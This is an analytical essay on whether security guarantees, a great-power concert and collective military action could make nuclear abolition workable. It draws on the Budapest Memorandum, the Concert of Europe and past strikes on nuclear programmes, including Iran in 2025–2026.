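The American alliances that Ford wanted to keep strong rest partly on nuclear weapons. More than thirty countries rely on a US promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, known as the nuclear umbrella. Abolition would remove the umbrella, but these countries would still face the neighbours that made them want it. They would need another promise to replace it, and they would have to believe that promise.

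An ally could need help against a neighbour with stronger conventional forces, as Estonia has in Russia, or against a violator that has built a few warheads when no friendly state has any. In his chapter for Perkovich and Acton's volume, Lawrence Freedman wrote that Western conventional strength now deters conventional attacks by itself, but does not solve the problem of a non-nuclear state facing a nuclear threat.

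In the model used earlier, a guarantee works by reducing what a frightened state would gain from a bomb. That state expected a gain of 40 and a loss of 30. If others detect nine in ten breaches and respond in time to three in ten of those they detect, cheating is worthwhile until the gain falls to about 11. A guarantee would therefore have to remove almost three-quarters of the bomb's value to the state.

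### Promises not to attack and promises to help

A negative security assurance is a promise not to attack, and it usually covers only nuclear attack. A positive assurance is a promise to help a victim of attack. A defence treaty goes further, because its members agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. NATO's treaty, however, requires each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary". Troops stationed on an ally's territory make the promise harder to break, since an attacker would have to fight the guarantor's own soldiers.

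Most states without nuclear weapons have only assurances. The United Nations' *Developments with Regard to Effective International Arrangements to Assure Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1995) traces their history. During the NPT negotiations, non-aligned countries asked for a firm promise in the treaty that nuclear powers would not use the weapons against them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union preferred to deal with the matter at the UN, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining.

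In Resolution 255 the Security Council recognised that if a state without nuclear weapons faced nuclear aggression or the threat of it, the Council's permanent members "would have to act immediately in accordance with their obligations" under the UN Charter. It also welcomed "the intention expressed by certain States" to help the victim. Neither clause created a new duty, because the Charter obligations already existed and the states had expressed only an intention. Many non-aligned governments said this fell short of what they had asked for. In 1990 Egypt proposed mandatory action by the Council and the nuclear powers, with sanctions against any state that used nuclear weapons on a treaty member that had none on its territory. The conference that discussed the proposal ended without a final declaration.

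The UN Security Council returned to the subject on 11 April 1995, six days before a conference that would decide whether to extend the NPT indefinitely. Its Resolution 984, *Security assurances* (1995), is more specific. If a nuclear attack or threat occurs, the permanent members "will bring the matter immediately to the attention of the Council" and seek help for the victim. Other states may offer technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian assistance, and the Council will recommend procedures for obtaining compensation from the aggressor, but no state committed itself to fight.

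These resolutions would offer little reassurance after abolition. They do not cover a conventional invasion, and they leave the victim to seek help from a Security Council where the aggressor or its protector may have a veto. The accompanying negative assurances would lose most of their meaning, because law-abiding states would have no nuclear weapons to refrain from using and nobody would trust a violator's promise.

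### What the Budapest Memorandum required

Ukraine got security assurances in a separate document. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. According to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022), Ukraine wanted security assurances, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and money to dismantle its missiles and their facilities. Russia agreed to provide the compensation, and the United States provided the money for dismantling. Russia, Britain and the United States gave the assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT.

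The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) has six points. Set beside later events, they look like this:

| Point | What the three powers promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows | Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022 |
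| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to subordinate Ukraine to their interests | In 2013 Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border to discourage a trade agreement with the EU |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffered or was threatened with aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used" | Russia made nuclear threats but did not use the weapons |
| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies | No state used them |
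| 6 | To consult if a question arose about these commitments | Russia stayed away from the talks in 2014 |

Euromaidan Press (2014) noted that the political and economic promises mattered most to Ukraine's leaders but did little more than repeat the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 agreement on European borders and security. Russia already had a duty under these agreements not to invade Ukraine.

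When Russia seized Crimea, the United States and Britain met Ukraine's foreign minister in Paris on 5 March 2014 for the consultations required by the sixth point. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, was in the city but did not attend. Ten days later Russia vetoed an American draft resolution in the Security Council. The Western governments imposed sanctions, and Britain later sent military trainers, but the United States did not approve sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles until December 2017. On 19 February 2022 President Zelensky asked for new consultations under the memorandum, and Russia invaded five days later.

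The United States and Britain did much more for Ukraine after the 2022 invasion than the memorandum required. The United States alone had given about $67 billion in military aid by January 2025. But neither country sent troops to fight, and in March 2025 President Trump suspended American weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing, which the memorandum did not require, for about a week to press Ukraine towards negotiations.

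Russia offered two excuses. Vladimir Putin suggested in March 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Sergei Lavrov claimed in 2016 that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. The first three points contradict Lavrov, and Putin's argument would let any government escape a treaty with a neighbour whenever that neighbour's government fell.

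Ukrainians have also argued that their Western partners owed them more. The English title uses the word "assurances", but the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian texts use words that mean "guarantees". The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, reports that the United States and Britain consider their commitment limited largely because of the English word. But none of the three versions contains a promise to defend Ukraine, so the difference in wording matters less than it seems. Ukraine lost Crimea in 2014 even though Britain and the United States kept the promises they had made.

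A state considering giving up its last nuclear weapons would know that Russia attacked Ukraine despite being one of its three guarantors. The state would probably insist on a promise to fight on its behalf, from guarantors that had their own reasons to keep that promise. Ukraine came to the same conclusion, and in the 2025 ceasefire talks it asked for commitments modelled on NATO's.

### Reassuring allies without alarming rivals

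A promise to fight might be more credible in a disarmed world. President Biden refused to send troops to Ukraine in 2022 because he feared a third world war with a nuclear-armed Russia. If neither side had nuclear weapons, an American president would risk much less by intervening, and potential aggressors would know that.

Russia and China also know how strong American conventional forces are. That strength makes an American guarantee believable to Estonia, but it would also make abolition dangerous to Russia. Perkovich and colleagues quote Les Aspin, a former US defence secretary, who said that nuclear weapons had been America's "equalizer" against Soviet armies and could now serve its adversaries in the same way.

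The Adelphi Paper's conditions for abolition, which Brad Roberts lists in his chapter for Perkovich and Acton, contain this conflict. America's allies would have to trust its conventional forces to arrive quickly and defend them decisively, while Russia and China would have to be confident that they need not fear those forces. Permanently stationing troops in Estonia could help meet both conditions if the troops had the weapons to hold ground but not to strike deep into Russia. It would also deal with the problem of distance, since Perkovich and colleagues doubt that the United States could always deploy in time to defeat a Russian assault on a Baltic state or a Chinese assault on Taiwan. But a garrison strong enough to hold until help came would be far larger than the NATO battlegroup that has been in Estonia since 2017, and Taiwan has no American garrison or defence treaty.

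Even a large garrison might not be enough against a violator with warheads. Roberts thought the Adelphi Paper had concentrated on the state that hides a bomb and neglected the one that openly threatens others with its bombs and sets out to conquer. He asked whether the publics of the major powers would let their governments confront such a state without nuclear weapons of their own, and whether conventional forces could defeat it quickly enough to save the millions who might die in a longer war.

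### Müller's concert

Harald Müller, who directed a peace research institute in Frankfurt, argued in his chapter for Perkovich and Acton that disarmament could proceed only if the nuclear-armed states trusted one another's intentions and could deal with spoilers together, in extreme cases by joint military action. Rivalry would make this unity impossible. A great power looking for allies would find a rule-breaker useful as a foothold against its competitor, and would see using force to discipline the rule-breaker as a gain for the other side.

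Müller's remedy was a great-power concert, a standing arrangement modelled on the Concert of Europe that followed the Napoleonic wars. It would have seven rules:

1. The members recognise one another as equals.
2. They renounce military strategies that depend on superiority and overwhelming offensive power.
3. They respect one another's vital interests, including a secure region around each member.
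4. They consult permanently on matters of common and global concern.
5. They renounce the unilateral use of force.
6. They consult more intensively as soon as a crisis looms.
7. None of them seeks a one-sided advantage in a crisis.

He added a condition that the nineteenth-century powers had not observed. The members must respect the integrity of smaller states that abide by international law, because otherwise those states would have a reason to want nuclear weapons.

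This condition conflicts with the third rule. In December 2021 Russia demanded a treaty that would keep Ukraine out of NATO, and said its own security required this. Under Müller's rules, Russia could claim a right to a secure region and Ukraine a right to choose its allies, and the rules do not settle which claim would prevail. If the concert sided with its strongest members, small states would have the reason to want a bomb that Müller hoped to remove.

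Müller did not expect the Security Council to become a concert soon, because its membership was hard to update. He suggested enlarging the G8, the club of rich industrial countries plus Russia, by adding at least China and India. Instead, the other members suspended Russia in 2014 for annexing Crimea, and the group became the G7.

Müller also argued that disarmament would change what states fear. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed in the Stockholm Document to admit foreign observers to its military manoeuvres. Experts recognised this as an important change, but none predicted that the process would end in German unification, which took place only four years later. Müller therefore thought it a mistake to specify the last steps to zero in advance, since some of the obstacles might disappear on the way. He proposed two standing expert groups, one on verification and one on compliance and enforcement,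 which would keep revising their drafts as conditions changed.

He was right that today's fears are a poor guide to the next generation's, but those fears may not diminish. Freedman warned that disarmament becomes dangerous when arsenals are so small that every warhead matters. Roberts expected the United States and Russia to worry more about each other's smaller advantages as their totals fell. Their relations since 2008 have shown how quickly trust can disappear. Governments can leave the details of enforcement to their successors, but someone will have to settle them before the last weapons are eliminated.

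### How long the Concert of Europe held

As Müller wrote, the original Concert kept peace among Europe's great powers for more than a generation. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed in 1815 to meet regularly, and they admitted France in 1818. No two of the five fought each other between the Battle of Waterloo in June 1815 and March 1854, almost 39 years. Müller also pointed out that they had very different constitutions, from relatively liberal Britain to autocratic Russia.

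The peace ended when one of the powers broke the rules. In July 1853 Tsar Nicholas I occupied the Ottoman provinces that are now part of Romania, to force the sultan to accept Russian protection of his Orthodox Christian subjects. The other four powers drafted a compromise in Vienna. Russia accepted it and the Ottomans asked for changes. Then a leaked Russian document suggested that the tsar thought the text gave him everything he had demanded. Britain and France went to war with Russia the following spring.

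The Concert had already weakened by then. Revolutions in 1848 had driven out Metternich, the Austrian chancellor who had done much to create it, and France had a new emperor, Napoleon III, who wanted to undo the settlement of 1815. The great powers fought three more wars among themselves by 1871. They still held conferences when it suited them, but Germany refused the one Britain proposed in July 1914 to prevent a general war.

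In 1839 all five powers of the Concert guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. The guarantee held for 75 years, until Germany, the successor to Prussia, invaded in August 1914. As in Ukraine, the attacker was a guarantor. Britain declared war the same day, partly because it did not want a hostile power on the Channel coast. Its guarantee did not prevent the invasion or the four years of occupation that followed, but it helped to restore Belgium's independence.

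The Concert could restrain powers that wanted to remain members in good standing. If a great power stopped caring about its standing, the others could restrain it only by going to war. The Concert's record therefore supports Müller's view that regular consultation can keep rivals at peace for decades, but gives less reason to hope that a concert could enforce a ban against one of its own members.

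### Stable relations or commitment first

In their closing essay, *What's Next?*, Perkovich and Acton wrote that the concert model "deserves much greater attention", partly because it showed that abolition would not require a world government. The model also fitted their earlier argument that the nuclear-armed states could not collectively envisage a ban until the conflicts over Taiwan, Kashmir, Palestine and perhaps Russia's periphery were resolved or at least durably stabilised. Frank Miller, a former US defence official, replied that if anyone could meet such conditions, abolition would become enormously easier. He complained that the paper had assumed the political problems away.

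The argument for great-power enforcement is circular. Enforcing a ban requires the great powers to be united, but they will accept a ban only if they are already on good terms, and then they would have much less need of enforcement. Perkovich and Acton hoped to avoid this problem through small reciprocal steps, in which political improvements and arms reductions would encourage each other. This is a plausible way to reach zero, but the same problem could return if relations later worsened. Relations among the signatories of the Budapest Memorandum were good in 1994, but they deteriorated, and the promise failed less than twenty years after it was made. A ban would have to survive similar changes for as long as people know how to build the bomb.

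Jonathan Schell wanted the commitment to abolition to come before the obstacles were resolved. He thought Perkovich and Acton had turned obstacles into preconditions by listing them without the reasons for overcoming them. He proposed that an American president first declare abolition national policy, after a full review, congressional hearings and a long public debate. Washington would then seek the agreement of the other nuclear powers, and together they would stop proliferation at once and work out the difficult last steps as they went. Schell compared this to planning D-Day, when the Allies committed to a goal and planned in advance for each obstacle.

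Schell argued that the great powers would no longer be divided over violators once they had staked their own security on abolition. He found it "unimaginable" that a Russia and China planning to live without nuclear weapons would permit Iran to have them. Perkovich and Acton largely agreed that commitment has this effect. They noted that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up their weapons while Washington and Moscow were making deep cuts, and that the same climate helped to draw in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Ukraine's experience since then is the strongest argument against their view.

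The ban on chemical weapons is a better test of Schell's claim. In 2017, Russia announced that it had destroyed its declared stockpile and also cast the veto that protected Syria. Giving up the weapon did not make Russia enforce the ban against an ally. A defender of Schell could reply that a nuclear bomb would threaten Russia far more than Syrian chlorine or sarin did, but Russia's dealings with North Korea suggest that the greater threat may matter little when the violator is a friend.

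President Obama's April 2009 speech in Prague, which committed the United States to seek a world without nuclear weapons, came closest to the declaration Schell wanted. Perkovich (2017), in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, described what followed. Russian leaders suspected a plot to increase America's military advantage, and French officials privately feared the speech would encourage demands for hasty disarmament. Pakistan and North Korea went on building weapons, the American nuclear establishment mobilised to defend its programmes, and leaders of countries without nuclear weapons, whom Obama might have expected to help, turned to other priorities. The main result was New START, a modest treaty. The episode suggests that rivals judge a commitment to abolition by its effect on the balance of power. It does not refute Schell, because Obama had not held the long debate Schell recommended and said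 the goal might not be reached in his lifetime.

### Whether rivals could live disarmed

In 2009 Perkovich and Acton called abolition a potentially "realistic organizing principle" for relations among states. Perkovich had become more pessimistic by March 2025, when he and his Japanese co-authors published their study of the politics of abolition. The study presents abolition, which it calls "disarmed competition", as one of three ways for rivals to compete. It concludes that under present conditions, governments that still distrusted one another could not live without nuclear weapons.

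Their main reason is that nuclear-armed states fear conventional defeat more than they fear a conventional war turning nuclear. North Korea's leaders fear an American and South Korean attack that would remove them from power. Pakistan faces a much larger India, and China probably worries that without its deterrent the United States would intervene over Taiwan. These fears would remain even if every other state offered to disarm, so a concert would have to settle the disputes behind them or provide guarantees the weaker side trusted.

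Domestic politics in a disarmed country would cause further trouble. In 2009 the American strategist Thomas Schelling asked whether people in such a world would be free to campaign for nuclear rearmament. Perkovich and colleagues take up his question. Banning such campaigns would restrict political freedom, but if a government allowed them, analysts in rival countries would probably assume the worst about any party that won support by promising to rebuild the bomb.

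They therefore find it extremely difficult to imagine leaders risking their careers on disarmament until the major powers can reliably enforce international law even against the strongest states. Those states have not agreed to let others enforce unwelcome interpretations of the law on them, and nuclear weapons help Russia, Israel and the United States prevent it. Abolition would remove that protection, but the strongest states would keep their conventional forces and economic power, and Russia and the United States would keep their Security Council vetoes.

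For now the study recommends "stabilized competition". Washington, Moscow and Beijing would accept that none of them can escape the others' retaliation, stop seeking the ability to destroy one another's deterrents, and hold regular high-level talks. Much of this resembles the first stage of Müller's plan, and a concert could begin this way while its members still had their arsenals. America's allies would keep the nuclear umbrella, so this stage would not test whether they would trust a non-nuclear promise instead.

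## Collective military action

A promise to defend a disarmed ally is only as credible as the conventional forces behind it, which the guarantor would have to use if a violator ignored warnings and sanctions. In their closing essay, Perkovich and Acton thought a world without nuclear weapons would inevitably need some way to authorise force. The Adelphi Paper lists the possible uses of that force in one sentence, as ending a violation, destroying threatening capabilities and, in the extreme case, removing a threatening government.

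A coalition might have to destroy a nuclear programme before it produces a weapon, defeat a state that already has a few weapons, or overthrow the state's government.

### What each task requires

To destroy a programme, attackers must know where its plants and workshops are, and where the violator keeps any bomb material it has made. Enrichment halls and reactors are large and cannot move, but a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium fits in the boot of a car. The attackers might have only hours to act if the violator had prepared everything else in advance, or several years if it had just begun to build centrifuges. The undeclared enrichment plant is a favourable target because inspectors have found it. A raid could destroy it in a night, but governments would still have to consider whether there was a second plant.

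Defeating a nuclear-armed state requires much better information. Attackers would need to find every warhead and launcher and destroy them within minutes or hours, before the leader could order a launch. In the Gulf War of 1991, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for six weeks with full control of the air, but the US Air Force's survey of the war could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Israel did better against Iran in June 2025, disabling about half of its launchers in twelve days by Israel's own count, but that would be far too few if the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

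Removing a government takes ground troops, some idea of who will rule afterwards, and a plan to secure the bomb material and the scientists before they scatter. An army can topple a government in weeks but may need years to control the country. The attempt also makes nuclear use more likely, because a leader who expects to lose power, and probably his life, has little reason to hold back even his last warhead.

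### Who may lawfully order it

The Security Council can authorise any of these operations if no permanent member vetoes it. The only other legal ground for using force in the UN Charter is Article 51, which preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States that use this right must report to the Council immediately, and they may fight only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

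Some lawyers read the article literally, while others accept a strike against an imminent attack. Those who accept one usually apply a test that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out in the 1840s after British troops destroyed an American steamer. It requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel advising the UN secretary-general considered a state that was acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. The panel concluded that a government worried about such a distant threat should take its case to the Council.

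On that reading, nobody could lawfully bomb the undeclared plant without a Council vote. If the violator invaded a neighbour, the victim and states helping it could lawfully fight back without a vote, so a veto could not block them. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, so they could overthrow the invader's government only if nothing less would end the attack. The law thus gives other states more freedom to act once the violator is armed and at war than it does earlier, when an air raid would carry the least risk for them.

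A ban on nuclear weapons could widen that freedom. Its parties could consent in advance to the destruction of any undeclared bomb plant on their territory, much as African Union members agreed in 2000 that the union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if a later government withdraws it, and the African Union has never sent troops into a country against its government's will. States that resist automatic trade sanctions are also unlikely to agree in advance to air strikes.

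### Whether a few warheads could protect a conquest

Perkovich and Acton expected that a violator with ten warheads that invaded its neighbour would lose the territory before long, partly because missile defences and modern air forces could blunt a nuclear attack meant to frighten other states off. Conventional missiles and aircraft would also threaten whatever warheads the invader had left. They presented this as an argument that cold-blooded analysts might make to nervous governments, and added that it holds only if the ban permits missile defences and the defences work.

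Missile defences would have to be much better than today's. Israel has some of the densest in the world, and its defence ministry claimed that they stopped 86 per cent of the Iranian ballistic missiles they engaged in June 2025. If ten nuclear missiles each had an independent 14 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 78 per cent. If the defences stopped 95 per cent, it would still be about 40 per cent. The violator could also avoid missile defences by sending a warhead by ship or lorry.

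The war in Ukraine has weakened Perkovich and Acton's other argument, that nuclear weapons have been of little use for conquest. Russia has held roughly a fifth of the country since 2022, and fear of its nuclear weapons helped keep Western troops out. A renegade with ten warheads and a smaller army could not expect to do as well. But NATO's members decided not to fight Russia even though they had nuclear weapons, and the states facing the renegade would have none.

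Brad Roberts thought the Adelphi Paper painted "too benign a picture" of such a renegade and complained that the paper gave it little more than a paragraph. He doubted that publics would support a fight and that conventional forces could win it quickly enough. He also asked whether those forces alone could deter the renegade.

Roberts also thought the coming decades might produce a nuclear-armed state with a revolutionary ideology. Today's "rogue states" have mostly attacked their neighbours and their own citizens, whereas a revolutionary government might use nuclear threats to redraw borders far more widely. Some members of al-Qaeda had already described a nuclear-armed caliphate of this kind. He placed the danger in the long period before the last warheads are eliminated, and concluded that the major powers would act responsibly only if they were confident they could stand up to such a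 state. In their reply on enforcement, Perkovich and Acton discussed a great power breaking the ban and did not answer Roberts's questions.

Past wars suggest that his doubts about speed are justified. The ground war that freed Kuwait in 1991 took only a hundred hours, but it followed five months of preparation and more than five weeks of bombing. Most of the coalition's supplies came through a few Saudi ports, and a single nuclear warhead could have closed any of them. A coalition against a state that rearms would have to assemble within range of its missiles before it could attack.

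The evidence on public opinion is mixed. In January 1991 the US Senate approved war with Iraq by only 52 votes to 47, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons. After the attacks of September 2001 it authorised force by 98 votes to none. A rearming state that destroyed an American city would probably unite the country against it, so it would do better to invade a small neighbour and threaten everyone else. A determined coalition would probably win in the end, as Perkovich and Acton argue, but the rearming state would not have to defeat it if it could persuade enough governments that they would lose a city by joining.

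### What attacks on nuclear programmes have achieved

No state has ever used force to disarm a country that had nuclear weapons, so there is little evidence about Roberts's renegade. North Korea, the one state to violate the NPT and then build a bomb, has never come under attack. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb North Korea's plutonium plants at Yongbyon, but the United States negotiated instead. American commanders had estimated that a resulting war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first ninety days, mostly because North Korea had so much artillery within range of Seoul.

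All the countries that did come under attack were without nuclear weapons, and the Council authorised force in only one of the cases below.

| Attack | Attackers' justification | Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Self-defence | Condemned the attack unanimously but imposed no penalty |
| US-led coalition on Iraq, January–February 1991 | Iraq's occupation of Kuwait | Had authorised force to free Kuwait |
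| United States and Britain on Iraq, December 1998 | Iraq's obstruction of inspectors | Had not authorised it |
| United States, Britain and others on Iraq, March 2003 | Banned weapons, under older resolutions | Had not agreed on a new resolution |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | None at the time | Took no action |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence | Met but adopted nothing |
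| Israel and the United States on Iran, from February 2026 | Preventing an Iranian bomb | Had not authorised it |

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had received its fuel, and it never ran. The raid was a complete tactical success, but its longer-term effect is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who studied the programme, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapon before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein then launched a secret programme to enrich uranium. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Both can be right, because the raid closed the plutonium route, which French engineers and IAEA inspectors were watching, and Iraq moved to unmonitored enrichment.

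Because of this secrecy, American planners began the 1991 bombing of Iraq with only two nuclear sites on their target list. After the ceasefire, inspectors eventually found more than twenty, sixteen of them major. The Air Force's survey concluded that the bombing had "no more than inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon.

Inspections ended Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear material and equipment as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors could go almost anywhere, backed by an embargo and the threat of more bombing. They demolished the main weapons buildings and had removed the last known bomb material by February 1994. This is the best precedent for disarming a violator by force, but it followed a crushing military defeat that Iraq had brought on itself by invading a neighbour.

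Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In the meantime, governments relied on guesses about its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Council that after three months they had found no sign that the programme had revived. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later. Their own search team reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

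The 2003 invasion of Iraq removed Saddam Hussein's government in about three weeks, but American troops stayed until December 2011. Nearly 4,500 of them died, along with more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Few legislatures would agree to another such war over an enrichment plant whose purpose was unclear.

Syria is the most favourable case for preventive strikes. On 5 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American intelligence agencies confidently identified as a nearly finished reactor of North Korean design. The agencies had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium, and President Bush had declined to bomb it for that reason. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. It cleared the ruins and allowed inspectors a single visit. The IAEA concluded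 in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Council, which did nothing. The strike succeeded because the project apparently depended on one building and foreign help, which was far from true of Iran.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Nine days later American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. The fighting stopped after twelve days, and President Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated closer to two years. The estimates differ partly because the delay can be measured in different ways. Rebuilding an enrichment industry takes years, but a state that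 still has nearly weapons-grade uranium needs only a small hidden plant to enrich it the rest of the way.

According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, the strikes probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 operating centrifuges. They also wrecked its only uranium ore mill and its only plant for turning the product into the gas that centrifuges use. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. Iran may be able to salvage some of nearly 4,000 other centrifuges, which were less vulnerable to blast because they were not running.

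Most of the concern is about uranium that Iran had already enriched. Before the attacks it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remains at one site. That leaves up to 240 kilograms, or about five weapons' worth, unaccounted for. The European Council on Foreign Relations places much of the stock under the bombed complex at Isfahan. American intelligence agencies say they watch the complex and would very probably detect an attempt to dig the uranium out, but Iran may have moved some of it before or during the bombing.

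Inspectors cannot settle the matter. The IAEA withdrew them for their safety by the end of June 2025. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament suspended cooperation because the agency had not condemned the attacks. An agreement to bring inspectors back collapsed when UN sanctions returned in September 2025. By November 2026 the Bushehr power station was the only significant declared site open to them. Before the war they had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, which covered the agency's report of 13 November. The agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

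One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reported that diplomats suspect it is in the tunnels at Isfahan but that nobody has confirmed its location or condition.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, and heavy bombing continued until early April. This time the attackers concentrated on sites where Iran might turn uranium into a weapon. DNA News Agency's *Israel, US focused strikes on nuclear weaponization over enrichment during Iran war* summarised an analysis of satellite images by the Institute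 for Science and International Security, a Washington research group founded by the former inspector David Albright. The targets included a partly underground complex called Min Zadai, which may have worked on the metal cores of bombs, and a fortified building for explosives tests at the Parchin military base. The institute identified between nine and twelve weapons-related sites that the attackers hit across both wars.

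The institute concluded that the damage had probably added significantly to the time Iran would need to make a bomb. American intelligence agencies saw no substantial change, according to Newsbeast's *Πόσες πυρηνικές εγκαταστάσεις του Ιράν καταστράφηκαν μέχρι στιγμής*, and Albright thought the visible destruction called for a fuller explanation. In August, specialists quoted in ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) said Iran could still do so in less than a year. Satellites can show a ruined laboratory but are much less useful for judging how quickly its staff could set up another.

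Reports on whether Iran is rebuilding also conflict. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* relayed CNN's finding in July that images showed repairs at Parchin and at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz itself. In October Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said he had no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities, though he may have meant only the declared ones. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) noted in September that Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain.

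Khamenei's death did not bring down the government, and Iran's position on inspections has hardened. The deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, almost fifteen months after finding it in noncompliance. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called this "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia and China would block any action. When Grossi briefed the Council in October, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda but lost by 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant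 nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

As far as outsiders knew in mid-November 2026, Iran had not built a bomb. That counts in favour of the strikes, but nobody can say how much they contributed, because American intelligence had judged before June 2025 that Iran was not building one. The loss of information is clearer. The attackers gave up near-daily inspections and had to rely on satellite images and spies, and in November the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

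Military action may also make inspections harder in other countries. As The Business Times observed, military action has followed IAEA findings on Iran twice in eighteen months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. A government that expects to be bombed after an unfavourable report has reason to keep inspectors out even if it has little to hide. Under a nuclear ban, such refusals would weaken detection, on which every other form of enforcement depends.

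Strikes by a few states could also discourage others from disarming. Perkovich and Acton thought the strongest states might act alone or in small coalitions if the Council did not, and that worry about this would strongly influence any decision to disarm. They wanted the United States to show that it would reliably forgo such interventions, so that others would give up their weapons and help enforce the ban. Israel or a coalition led by the United States carried out every attack in the table. The North Korean or Pakistani government could reasonably conclude from these attacks that it should keep its warheads.

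### An international nuclear force

One way to meet Roberts's objection would be to keep some nuclear weapons under international control. In *The International Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1994), the American analyst Roger Speed proposed doing this in stages. At first the nuclear powers would keep small arsenals but could use them only if a majority of the Security Council agreed, and the permanent members would retain their vetoes. Later they would hand their remaining weapons to an international force, which would maintain and target them and report to the Council. The force's only purpose would be to deter an outlaw state that had hidden or built nuclear weapons, and if necessary to retaliate. The permanent members would give up their vetoes for this purpose.

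Such a force could remove much of the advantage of keeping a few secret warheads. Governments facing a renegade would not have to rely on conventional forces alone or wait for the former nuclear powers to rebuild their weapons. Several other writers have suggested similar schemes. All of these schemes would require states to amend the NPT or replace it with a treaty that took precedence.

Perkovich and Acton found it implausible that competing states would hand their nuclear weapons to an international body. Speed's plan left out India, Pakistan and Israel, and each would almost certainly demand an equal say in running the arsenal. States without nuclear weapons might fear that an international body would actually use its weapons, unlike national governments, which have held back since 1945. Others might fear that it would never use them, so the weapons would deter nobody.

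While the veto remains, the greater risk seems to be that the force would never act, because one permanent member could protect a state that rearmed. Without the veto, the risk that the force would act too readily becomes more serious. If a simple majority still sufficed, eight of the Council's fifteen members could order a nuclear attack, and some of them might be far from any retaliation. A threat to use nuclear weapons is most believable from a country fighting for its survival, but under Speed's plan most of the governments making the decision would be in no danger, and the threatened country might not have a seat.

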